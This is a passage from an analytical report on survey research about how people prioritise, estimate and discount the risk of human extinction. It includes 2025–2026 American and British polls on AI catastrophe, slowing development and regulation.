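Participants disagreed strongly about where to rank preventing extinction, which the average rank doesn't show. The standard deviation (a measure of spread) of its ranks was 2.7, compared with 1.6 for healthcare. It would have been about 2.3 for every goal if everyone had ordered the list at random. Ranks can be more spread out than random ones only if people favour the two ends of the list, so many participants must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

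People can agree in a survey that preventing extinction should come first without giving anything up, and they might have said the same about healthcare if asked. Other surveys that leave out competing goals also find strong support. A 2022 YouGov poll found that 84% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for a pandemic, 79% for nuclear war and 57% for an asteroid strike. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports that 66% of 1,012 New Zealanders wanted specific plans for disasters such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 60% wanted a dedicated agency to monitor these risks. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure.

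The list of eight goals may understate how much people care about the causes of extinction they consider most likely, because it did not include climate change or nuclear war. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years. Climate change was named by 58%, nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction by 42%, pandemics by 37% and AI by 9%. Someone who ranks "human extinction" sixth could still want the government to put climate policy near the top.

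### How likely people think extinction is

People's estimates of the chance of extinction do not support the idea that they rank it low because they think it almost certainly won't happen. In both 2022 and 2024, the median American in the studies by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%. The median Chinese participant, asked in 2023 about this century, put it at 15%, but the samples were small enough that the difference between the countries could be due to chance. In each sample, about three-quarters of people put the chance at 1% or more. The median estimate in a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk was 6%.

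An earlier American survey, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* (2018), found the same median estimate for a century. Its 395 participants estimated the percentage chance that humans would "go extinct" or "be wiped out", and the wording made no significant difference.

| Period | Median chance | Average chance | Share answering 0% | Share answering 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 8% | 34% | 6% |
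| 100 years | 5% | 16% | 20% | 13% |
| 500 years | 20% | 29% | 7% | 30% |

The averages are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Taken literally, the medians also imply an odd pattern in which the risk is 1% in the first 50 years, about 4% in the next 50, and about 2% in every 50 years after that. Participants more likely chose a number that felt right for each period without checking whether the numbers were consistent. They were still fairly sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 65 out of 100 in the figure for a century, although 49 people commented that they rarely or never think about extinction.

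Changing the answer format can greatly change people's estimates. In 2017, the researcher Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people the same question about the chance of extinction within 50 years, offering 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. The median was 1% in one sample and 0.00001% in the other. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The lowest answer it offered was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and it described a 20% chance as a "slight possibility". In that survey, 24% of people put the risk that humans would be wiped out within 100 years at 50% or more, almost twice the share among Americans who typed their own number.

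Asking when extinction will happen gives a different impression. In the 2022 British poll, 15% expected it within 500 years and 23% thought humans would never die out. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction in the next 500 years has no reason to pick that period as their best guess, so these answers are compatible with a median estimate of 20%.

In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, nearly a third of 1,409 Americans said the world would end in their lifetime. The participants came from six religious and nonreligious groups. Some of them, especially Evangelical Protestants and Muslims, tended to see the end as a step towards something better, so for them the end of the world is not the same as extinction.

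Mentioning causes may also raise estimates of extinction risk. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, fewer than were concerned about several specific ways it might happen. That is illogical, since extinction must be at least as likely as extinction from one particular cause. Coleman and colleagues may have seen the same effect. In 2023, they listed nuclear war, an asteroid, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples, and the median estimate among people who had received no training was 12%. When they asked about extinction in 2024 without giving examples, the median was 5%.

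### The likelihood that would make it the top priority

Most people therefore see extinction as a real possibility. Coleman and colleagues next asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. For 71.4% of Americans and 64.3% of Chinese participants, the likelihood they required was higher than their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standard extinction was not likely enough to come first.

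These answers conflict with the agreement found in the same American sample. Of the participants, 62.7% said that preventing extinction should be the highest priority and 71.4% set a standard that the risk did not meet, so at least 34% must have done both. Those who did evidently did not treat the two questions as equivalent.

A required likelihood of 30% is very high if people are weighing expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. With 8 billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction means 2.4 billion expected deaths, and even a 5% chance means 400 million.

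However, the chance of a disaster does not by itself determine how much to spend on preventing it. Money spent on a 30% risk would be wasted if nobody could reduce it. A policy that lowered the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, and whether it should be the top priority would depend on its cost. Coleman and colleagues did not tell participants what prevention would cost or achieve, so a person could answer 30% without making an arithmetic mistake. They may have guessed that governments could do something effective only if the danger were very large.

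### Two attempts to change the answers

Coleman and colleagues then tested whether lowering the likelihood people require would also raise the priority they give to preventing extinction. In January 2023 they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be to become the highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Considering the city should make these people notice that extinction is far worse and set a lower likelihood for it.

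People who answered only about extinction required a median likelihood of 20% before they would put preventing it first, while those who had considered the city first required 9.5%. This adjustment was tiny compared with the difference in deaths. The world has 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who counted expected deaths and would put saving the city first only if its destruction were certain should put preventing extinction first at a chance of 0.0125%. These judgments were insensitive to the number of deaths, as were many of the answers about saving lives.

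Everyone then compared reducing extinction risks with healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risks). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues concluded that people do not base their priorities mainly on how likely extinction is and how likely it would need to be.

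The experiment was not a strong test of that conclusion. The city question raised the share of people whose risk estimate met their own standard from 25% to 37%. If only the additional 12% of people had a new reason to change their priorities, each would have had to move about 1.5 points on the scale for the researchers to detect a difference between the groups.

In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues tried teaching people to use expected value. About half of the 568 American participants took a 10-to-15-minute course on estimating how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, then multiplying the two. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, which made preparing for it worth the cost. The trainees practised on three problems, and 85.4% solved at least two. The researchers then told them to apply the method to the questions about extinction.

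| Measure | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Median required likelihood | 22% | 20% |
| Average priority, from −3 to +3 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Median estimated chance of extinction | 12% | 5% |
| Share whose required likelihood exceeded their estimate | 61% | 77% |

The training barely changed people's priorities or how likely they said extinction would have to be for preventing it to come first. It also lowered their estimates of the risk, which Coleman and colleagues had not expected, so more people than before thought extinction was too unlikely for preventing it to come first. Practising on unlikely events may have made participants more willing to give low estimates.

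### Why priorities do not follow from the numbers

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are "relatively fixed" and hard to change by reasoning about likelihood and harm. Other evidence also shows only a weak link between people's priorities and how likely or harmful they think a risk is. In the 2018 survey, people who thought extinction more likely wanted the government to give it slightly higher priority, but the correlation was about 0.18, so their estimates explained about 3% of the variation in priorities. Friedman (2014), in the *American Journal of Political Science*, found that Americans had a good idea of how many people various risks kill, with a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual deaths. But these perceptions explained little about which risks they wanted tackled. Their views about the victims and the proper role of government explained more.

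But the ratings from the two experiments differ too much to be called "fixed." People who were given neither the city question nor the training gave extinction an average priority of +0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in March. Both groups were Americans recruited through Prolific, and they compared extinction with the same five issues on the same scale. The 1.2-point gap is about twelve times the effect of the city question. In another American sample, Schubert and colleagues found that people on average rated funding extinction prevention as more important than funding other areas of government.

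The order of the questions may explain the change of sign. In January, participants imagined a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, rated their priorities soon after, and then estimated the likelihood of extinction. In March, they estimated the likelihood first. People may give a disaster higher priority after imagining everyone dying and lower priority after considering how unlikely it is. This is a guess, because Coleman and colleagues did not compare the two orders. The reversal shows that priorities can change a lot between surveys, even though an argument about expected value did not change them.

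People may also doubt that prevention would work. In 2022, 92.4% of the Americans surveyed said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but someone who believes that may still think that billions of dollars would barely change the odds. When the researchers asked in 2023 whether society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk this century, the average answer was 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a third of participants answered at or below the midpoint. Participants in another study thought governments could do the most (5.8 out of 7) and ordinary citizens the least (3.0). Healthcare and education, by contrast, have familiar remedies, and people can see whether governments deliver them. None of the five studies varied how much a programme would reduce the risk, which would test this explanation most directly.

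People may instead put present suffering first, though Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine this preference rigorously. The ranking partly fits this explanation, since the four highest goals all concern hardship that people face now. But car crashes also kill people now, and participants ranked them last. Friedman's results suggest this may be because people hold drivers responsible rather than the government. Extinction within the next 100 years could also kill many people alive today, so concern for the living is a reason to prevent it as well as a reason to spend elsewhere.

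The training may simply have failed to transfer. Working out the value of preparing for a volcano is easier than deciding what the loss of humanity is worth, and a short course can't supply that value. Participants also didn't know how much any policy would lower the risk, which they needed to know to compare it with healthcare. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may already have reasoned roughly this way before the training. That is hard to believe given the city experiment, in which the likelihood people required was still hundreds of times higher than it would be if they were counting expected deaths.

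Billet and colleagues' survey suggests that some beliefs about the end of the world matter for people's priorities. Participants read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war or pandemics. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that those who thought the end was near gave more support to extreme measures, such as devoting a massive part of the national budget to the problem, while those who expected God or another supernatural force to bring the end about gave less. These are correlations, and anxious people may both expect the end and favour drastic action, though the links remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and religious fundamentalism.

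Nearly all these results come from people who take online surveys for money. *The End of the World*, an Oregon Research Institute project funded until April 2028, is designed to ask nationally representative samples similar questions, including what other problems the money for preventing extinction could address.

### Dividing money between extinction risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three independent existential risks. For each risk, participants read how likely the disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would lower that chance. Their task was to minimise the probability that any of the three disasters occurred.

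Humanity has to survive every risk, so the chances of survival multiply. If the chance of surviving one danger is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, the overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% makes the overall chance 3.2%, but raising the 4% to 9% makes it 3.6%. The second increase is smaller in percentage points but helps more, because it more than doubles the chance of surviving the worse danger.

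Elga and colleagues calculated the best division for 120 such problems and compared it with the choices of 2,072 participants. People spread the money too evenly. They gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, as they should, but gave far too little extra to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the chances in terms of survival instead of disaster did not help, and neither did telling people by what factor the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. Of the people who were told those factors, 59% failed a check on whether they were following the task.

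These errors would matter less if the risks were as low as most people think. In a discussion of the results, Elga agreed that multiplying the chances of survival makes little difference when all the risks are close to zero. If people have a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first chance is worth only 10% more than the same improvement in the second. For risks of a few per cent, the best simple rule is to fund whatever reduces risk most per dollar. An even split can also be sensible in practice because the first dollars spent on a neglected danger usually achieve more than later ones, whereas in the experiment every dollar spent on a risk had the same effect.

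### The missing date

None of these researchers varied when extinction would happen. Coleman and colleagues asked about "this century" or the next 100 years, which could mean next year or the 2110s. A participant may rank extinction sixth because they think it is distant, unlikely or hard to prevent. The answers don't show which, so they can't be used to estimate a discount rate for extinction. Elga and colleagues also left timing out of their problems, and suggest that people might favour the more imminent risks regardless of probability.

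The 2018 survey weakly suggests that people don't give much more weight to near disasters. If they did, their estimates for the next 50 years should have predicted their priorities better than their estimates for the next 500, but the correlations were nearly the same (0.19 and 0.18). Both are so weak that they could hide a real effect of timing.

Ordinary discounting would not necessarily make extinction a minor concern. The median respondent in the American polls of the early 1990s counted 44 lives in a century as equal to one life now. At that ratio, 8 billion deaths in 100 years would weigh as much as about 180 million deaths today, and a 5% chance of those deaths would weigh as much as about 9 million deaths today. A survey could measure the effect of timing by telling one group that the danger is 10 years away and another that it is 90 years away, while giving both the same chance of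 extinction and the same prospect of reducing it.

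## Public support for reducing an AI catastrophe expected decades away

An AI catastrophe is a disaster in which advanced AI kills much or all of humanity. None of the studies described so far asked people to weigh such a catastrophe at a stated date, but their combined results allow a prediction. Suppose the catastrophe would happen in 30 years and kill 8 billion people.

### What discounting alone predicts

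Cropper and colleagues found that the median respondent valued saving one life today as much as saving 6 lives in 25 years or 11 lives in 50 years. The yearly discount rate fell from 7.4% to 4.8% between those delays, so a rate of about 6.9% is reasonable for 30 years, which makes one life today equal to about 8 later lives. Their hyperbolic curve gives 30 to the power 0.80, or about 15 later lives. The last row of the table uses the 400 lives implied by the Swedish estimate for 50 years, which exaggerates the discount for 30 years.

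| Source of the trade-off ratio | Later lives equal to one now | Deaths today equal to 8 billion in 30 years | The same at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1 | 8 billion | 400 million |
| American medians | 8 | 1 billion | 50 million |
| American hyperbolic curve | 15 | 530 million | 27 million |
| Swedish estimate for 50 years | 400 | 20 million | 1 million |

The 5% figure is the median American's estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause within a century, so it is probably too high for AI alone within 30 years. In the 2018 survey, the median estimate for extinction within 50 years was 1%. With a 1% chance, the catastrophe would still weigh as much as 10 million certain deaths today at a ratio of 8, or 5 million at a ratio of 15. Even with a one in 10,000 chance, it would weigh as much as 100,000 certain deaths today at a ratio of 8.

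The median discount on later lives therefore cannot explain why Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight goals. Someone who discounted later lives as much as the median respondent, and otherwise judged dangers by expected deaths, would consider the danger of extinction enormous.

### From hundreds of lives to billions

The calculation assumes that 8 billion deaths matter 80 million times as much as 100 deaths. The American polls offered respondents at most 15,000 lives saved later, and many had stopped reacting to larger numbers well before that point. This insensitivity to number could reduce the weight people give the catastrophe far more than its date does.

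Suppose a person's concern doubles each time the number of deaths grows tenfold, and a 5% chance cuts their concern to a twentieth. That is a little over four halvings, each equivalent to ten times fewer deaths, so this person is as concerned about a 5% chance of 8 billion deaths as about 380,000 certain deaths. The expected number of deaths is 400 million. Applying a trade-off ratio of 8 for the delay lowers the 380,000 to about 48,000. The weak response to the number of deaths reduces the weight of the catastrophe about a thousandfold, and the delay reduces it another eightfold.

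The doubling rule is only an illustration, but it roughly fits the experiment in which Coleman and colleagues asked people to think first about a city of one million. Under the rule, someone who would make saving the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain would make preventing extinction the top priority once its chance reached about 7%. The median answer in the experiment was 9.5%.

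The median also doesn't show that some people would hardly trade present lives for future ones at all. When asked to choose, 38% of respondents preferred saving 100 people now to saving 4,000 in 25 years. If they valued one life now as much as just over 40 later lives, a 5% chance of the catastrophe would still weigh as much as nearly 10 million deaths today. But if no number of later lives would change their minds, they would never rank preventing a disaster in 30 years above saving lives now. A public divided between such people and those who do add up lives would disagree sharply about extinction, as Americans did when they ranked the eight goals.

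Support also depends on whether voters think a policy would work. A policy that cut the chance of the catastrophe from 5% to 4.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, equivalent to 1 million present lives if eight future lives count as much as one today. A voter who gives the policy a one in ten chance of working would value it at 100,000 present lives. That is still a lot of lives, so moderate doubt can't explain indifference either. But a voter who thinks nothing can stop AI has no reason to support any policy against it.

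### A danger within most people's lifetimes

Most people alive now would still be alive in 30 years. In Barnfield's British survey, both age groups under 55 could expect to live through a 30-year delay. An AI catastrophe in 30 years would kill respondents, their friends and their grown-up children.

Findings about future generations therefore apply only in part. People give those born a century or more from now lower moral standing and feel less empathy for them, but this doesn't make them care less about a daughter who is now ten. The findings are relevant to people born over the next 30 years and to everyone who would never be born because of extinction. Most people don't judge extinction uniquely bad unless someone draws their attention to the lost future, so the deaths of people already living are probably the stronger reason for most of the public to support reducing the risk.

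Self-interest should then make younger people keener on prevention, because a 30-year-old today has decades of life to lose in 2056 and an 80-year-old has almost none. American polls are inconsistent on age. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI was moving too quickly. The Fox pollsters asked about the use of AI and the others about its development, which may explain part of the difference. Neither question mentioned extinction, so both are poor tests of whether people fear for their own lives.

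Students' answers about polluted water reaching their own farm suggest that a catastrophe within one's own lifetime can also feel distant. Kaplan and colleagues asked about delays of up to ten years and fitted a formula to the answers. Extended to 30 years, it gives about 13 out of 100 for concern and 8 for willingness to spend time on the problem. These figures are probably too low, because Sargisson and Schöner found that students stayed more concerned at long delays than such a formula predicts.

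### How many people fear it

When asked directly, many Americans say that AI could end humanity, but the share depends heavily on the question. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, 2026, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*).

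Figures are higher for questions about risk and concern. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

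| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

One person could consistently give several of these answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, as the median American did in Coleman's surveys, might call that a moderate risk and worry that AI "could" threaten humanity, but would not call extinction likely. The four polls also differed in sample and date. The gap between 27% and 53% for two questions that both used "likely" is harder to explain and is a reason not to rely on either figure alone.

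Concern has risen unevenly. YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 37% in March 2025, and YouGov (2025) found that it had risen to 43% later that year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the share had reached 61% among liberals, up from 42% in 2023, but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

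Political events are a likelier cause of this split than discounting, since nothing suggests that liberals became much more patient than conservatives in three years. President Trump has dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity and opposed a slowdown, and people often take their view of a new issue from politicians they support. In a poll of 18–21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

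### Where AI comes among the issues

Few people who think AI will probably end humanity treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. About 2% thought extinction likely and did, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other 73% of voters, about 4 in 73 ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in 18. Both fractions are rough because the published figures are rounded, but thinking extinction likely seems to have made almost no difference to how voters ranked AI.

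The same happens in open-ended questions. Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September 2026, 26% named government, 17% named inflation, and 1% gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology (Gallup, 2026, *Most Important Problem*). Gallup has no separate category for AI. Voters' top priorities for the midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

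These figures count against the idea that people rank extinction low because they think it improbable. Coleman and colleagues found a median required likelihood of 30% among Americans, and anyone who thinks it "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity is above that threshold. In September, 17% of Americans held this view. Even if everyone who told Gallup that month that technology was the country's most important problem came from this group, about 16 in 17 of the group would have named something else.

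Perhaps many of those 17% were expressing alarm and would not have given a figure near 100% if asked for one. Others may have thought that nothing could be done. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that people relate to the killer robots of the film *Terminator*, and that he could do nothing to control AI. His greatest worry about AI was losing his job.

The expected date of the catastrophe could also matter. The Politico poll didn't specify one, so respondents may have expected AI to destroy humanity in 2040 or in 2400. But at the median American discount rate, 8 billion deaths a century away still matter as much as about 180 million deaths today. A long delay can lead someone to rank such a danger below inflation only if they discount far more steeply than the median or don't respond to the size of the disaster.

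The wording of the ranking questions also makes people more likely to leave out a future worldwide danger, because Gallup asks about problems facing "this country today". A respondent who wanted the government to spend heavily on AI safety could still truthfully answer "inflation". A low ranking is therefore weak evidence that people would refuse to support prevention.

Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, on which polls gave little warning of how much Republicans would lose after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The Argument's data partly support him. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Voters also reward disaster relief more readily than preparedness.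 Human extinction would leave nobody to react, so public opinion could react only to smaller disasters that came first.

### Support for rules and for slowing down

Support for government action is much broader than AI's rank among public concerns would suggest. Most Americans have thought throughout 2026 that AI is moving too fast. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) put the share at 63% in February, and YouGov found 63% again in July. In late September it was 64% in a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, the University of Chicago's research organisation. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

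Most people also want stricter rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 74% said in March 2026 that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults a similar question, and 65% said the government had done "too little". In August, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

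Support for halting development varies much more. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that the technology was safe. Public First asked people to choose between a pause and continued development that "could bring significant benefits" (as summarised by the Express Tribune), and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. In a Quinnipiac poll with four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Americans in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also preferred slowing development to stopping it.

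Much of this variation probably comes from the answer options the polls offered. A slowdown attracts people who would otherwise have to choose between a pause and no change, just as the middle policy attracted many respondents in the British survey about three generations. The answers are consistent with a large majority favoring some restraint and a minority favoring a complete stop. People who fear AI also don't always support the strongest measure. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% of all respondents saw such a risk but did not choose a pause.

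In a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, voters who had to choose between policies preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Choosing between policies is a harder test of support than agreeing with one, but the group selected the alternatives and has an interest in the outcome.

Few of these questions mention a downside. Quinnipiac's came closest, with 86% supporting independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development and 9% opposing them. But a slower pace is a benefit to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. When Jacobs and Matthews attached a cost to pension reform, average support was only 40 out of 100. Nobody asked respondents in these AI polls how much tax they would pay for safety research, or how much they would give up if AI could cure diseases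 sooner.

Regulation may not need such sacrifices. A law that requires companies to test their models costs the government little and doesn't compete directly with hospitals or schools for money, so someone could rank healthcare far above preventing extinction and still support the law. Public priorities matter more for large spending programmes and for whether politicians take up the issue at all, because a law that most voters support but few consider a priority can take years to pass.

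People also support rules on AI for reasons other than the risk of extinction. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Support for standards therefore includes people who mainly fear job losses, fraud or surveillance. This makes it hard to estimate how many would support measures that address only a distant catastrophe, such as research into controlling systems more capable than people.

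Distrust could either weaken or strengthen support for AI rules. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither political party to handle it well. Distrustful voters were less willing to pay for a pension reform when the benefit was far off. But Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which gives people a reason to want rules even if they expect the government to apply them badly. The Future of Life Institute found that people preferred to have international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, rather than the companies, decide how AI develops. This fits the earlier finding that Americans would pay more tax if the law reserved the money for one purpose, since both arrangements limit what distrusted institutions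 can do.

### Distant harms beside present ones

Some critics worry that talk of a future catastrophe distracts from the harms AI already causes. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If people have a limited amount of concern and give present harms priority, a campaign about extinction would either have little effect or draw concern away from other causes.

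In an experiment published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi showed people narratives about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or ruins its future. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, these narratives made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about current harms.

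This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which worrying about one harm leaves a person less worry for another. It does not show how people would divide money or political effort between the two, because participants in such an experiment can express high concern about both without giving anything up.

The argument can also be about institutions, since a government could neglect present harms even if citizens' concern about them had not fallen. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of this argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI and so distracts from present harms. It questions whether the talk caused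 the investment, since the success of ChatGPT may have caused both, and whether more hype would necessarily take attention from present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

More Americans worry about technology's present harms than about extinction. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Discounting later harms could explain this gap, but so could a belief that extinction is less likely than misinformation, which people have already seen.

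Public concern about AI looks lower when pollsters don't mention AI first. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, 75% said they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. But when Elsey and Moss asked British adults to come up with the three most likely causes of human extinction, only 9% named AI. The two figures come from different years and measure different things, but most people who express concern when asked about AI probably do not think of it first when they think about the end of humanity.

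### If the catastrophe is closer than decades

The calculation assumes a catastrophe 30 years away, but some people who work on AI now fear one much sooner. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies publicly put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk have also called for slower development of advanced AI. This suggests that they consider the problem urgent, although it doesn't show how soon they expect a catastrophe.

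One researcher's odds are a personal judgment, and they leave a nearly 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens within the decade. The danger could come later or not at all. But the length of the delay matters, because the median respondent in the American polls valued one life today the same as 3 lives in ten years or about 8 in 30 years. At those rates, a 10% chance of 8 billion deaths in ten years would count as much as about 270 million deaths today, over five times as much as a 5% chance of the same toll in 30 years. The higher probability accounts for a factor of 2 and the earlier date for a factor of 2.7.

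A shorter delay would also change which earlier findings apply. Almost all the victims would be people alive today, so attitudes to future generations would hardly matter. Few people could assume that they would be dead by then or that later technology would have solved the problem, which are two reasons people neglect distant dangers. But a government with ten years has less time to build institutions and test rules, which gives people more reason to doubt that prevention would work.

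In the Annenberg survey, which took place before the September warnings, 42% of Americans surveyed thought AI's effects on the United States over the next ten years would be negative, and 17% thought they would be positive. The 42% do not necessarily expect a catastrophe, but they evidently expect some kind of harm within their own lifetimes.

The warnings in September 2026 were a rough natural test of how a near date affects opinion. They received wide coverage, and YouGov reported that concern was rising quickly. But the share who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in late September as in July, and Quinnipiac found little change since March in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late October, Saad reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran. Alarm about a catastrophe within ten years did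 not quickly make AI a leading issue, though it had to compete with an election campaign and a war. Many people may not have heard the researcher's date, and others may not have believed it.

A randomised experiment would separate the effect of the date from everything else that happened that month. The polls above give no date for the catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of harm people read about but not its date. A pollster could tell some respondents that experts expect the danger in 10 years and others in 30, keep the probability the same, and ask both groups how much tax they would pay to reduce the danger. If people discounted the danger at the median American rates and counted expected deaths, those who read the nearer date should give the catastrophe 2.7 times as much weight. The pension experiment suggests a smaller effect, since bringing the shortfall forward from 40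 years to 5 raised support by only 10 points out of 100. The pollster would also have to ask which date respondents believed, because many in the pension study did not believe the one they read.
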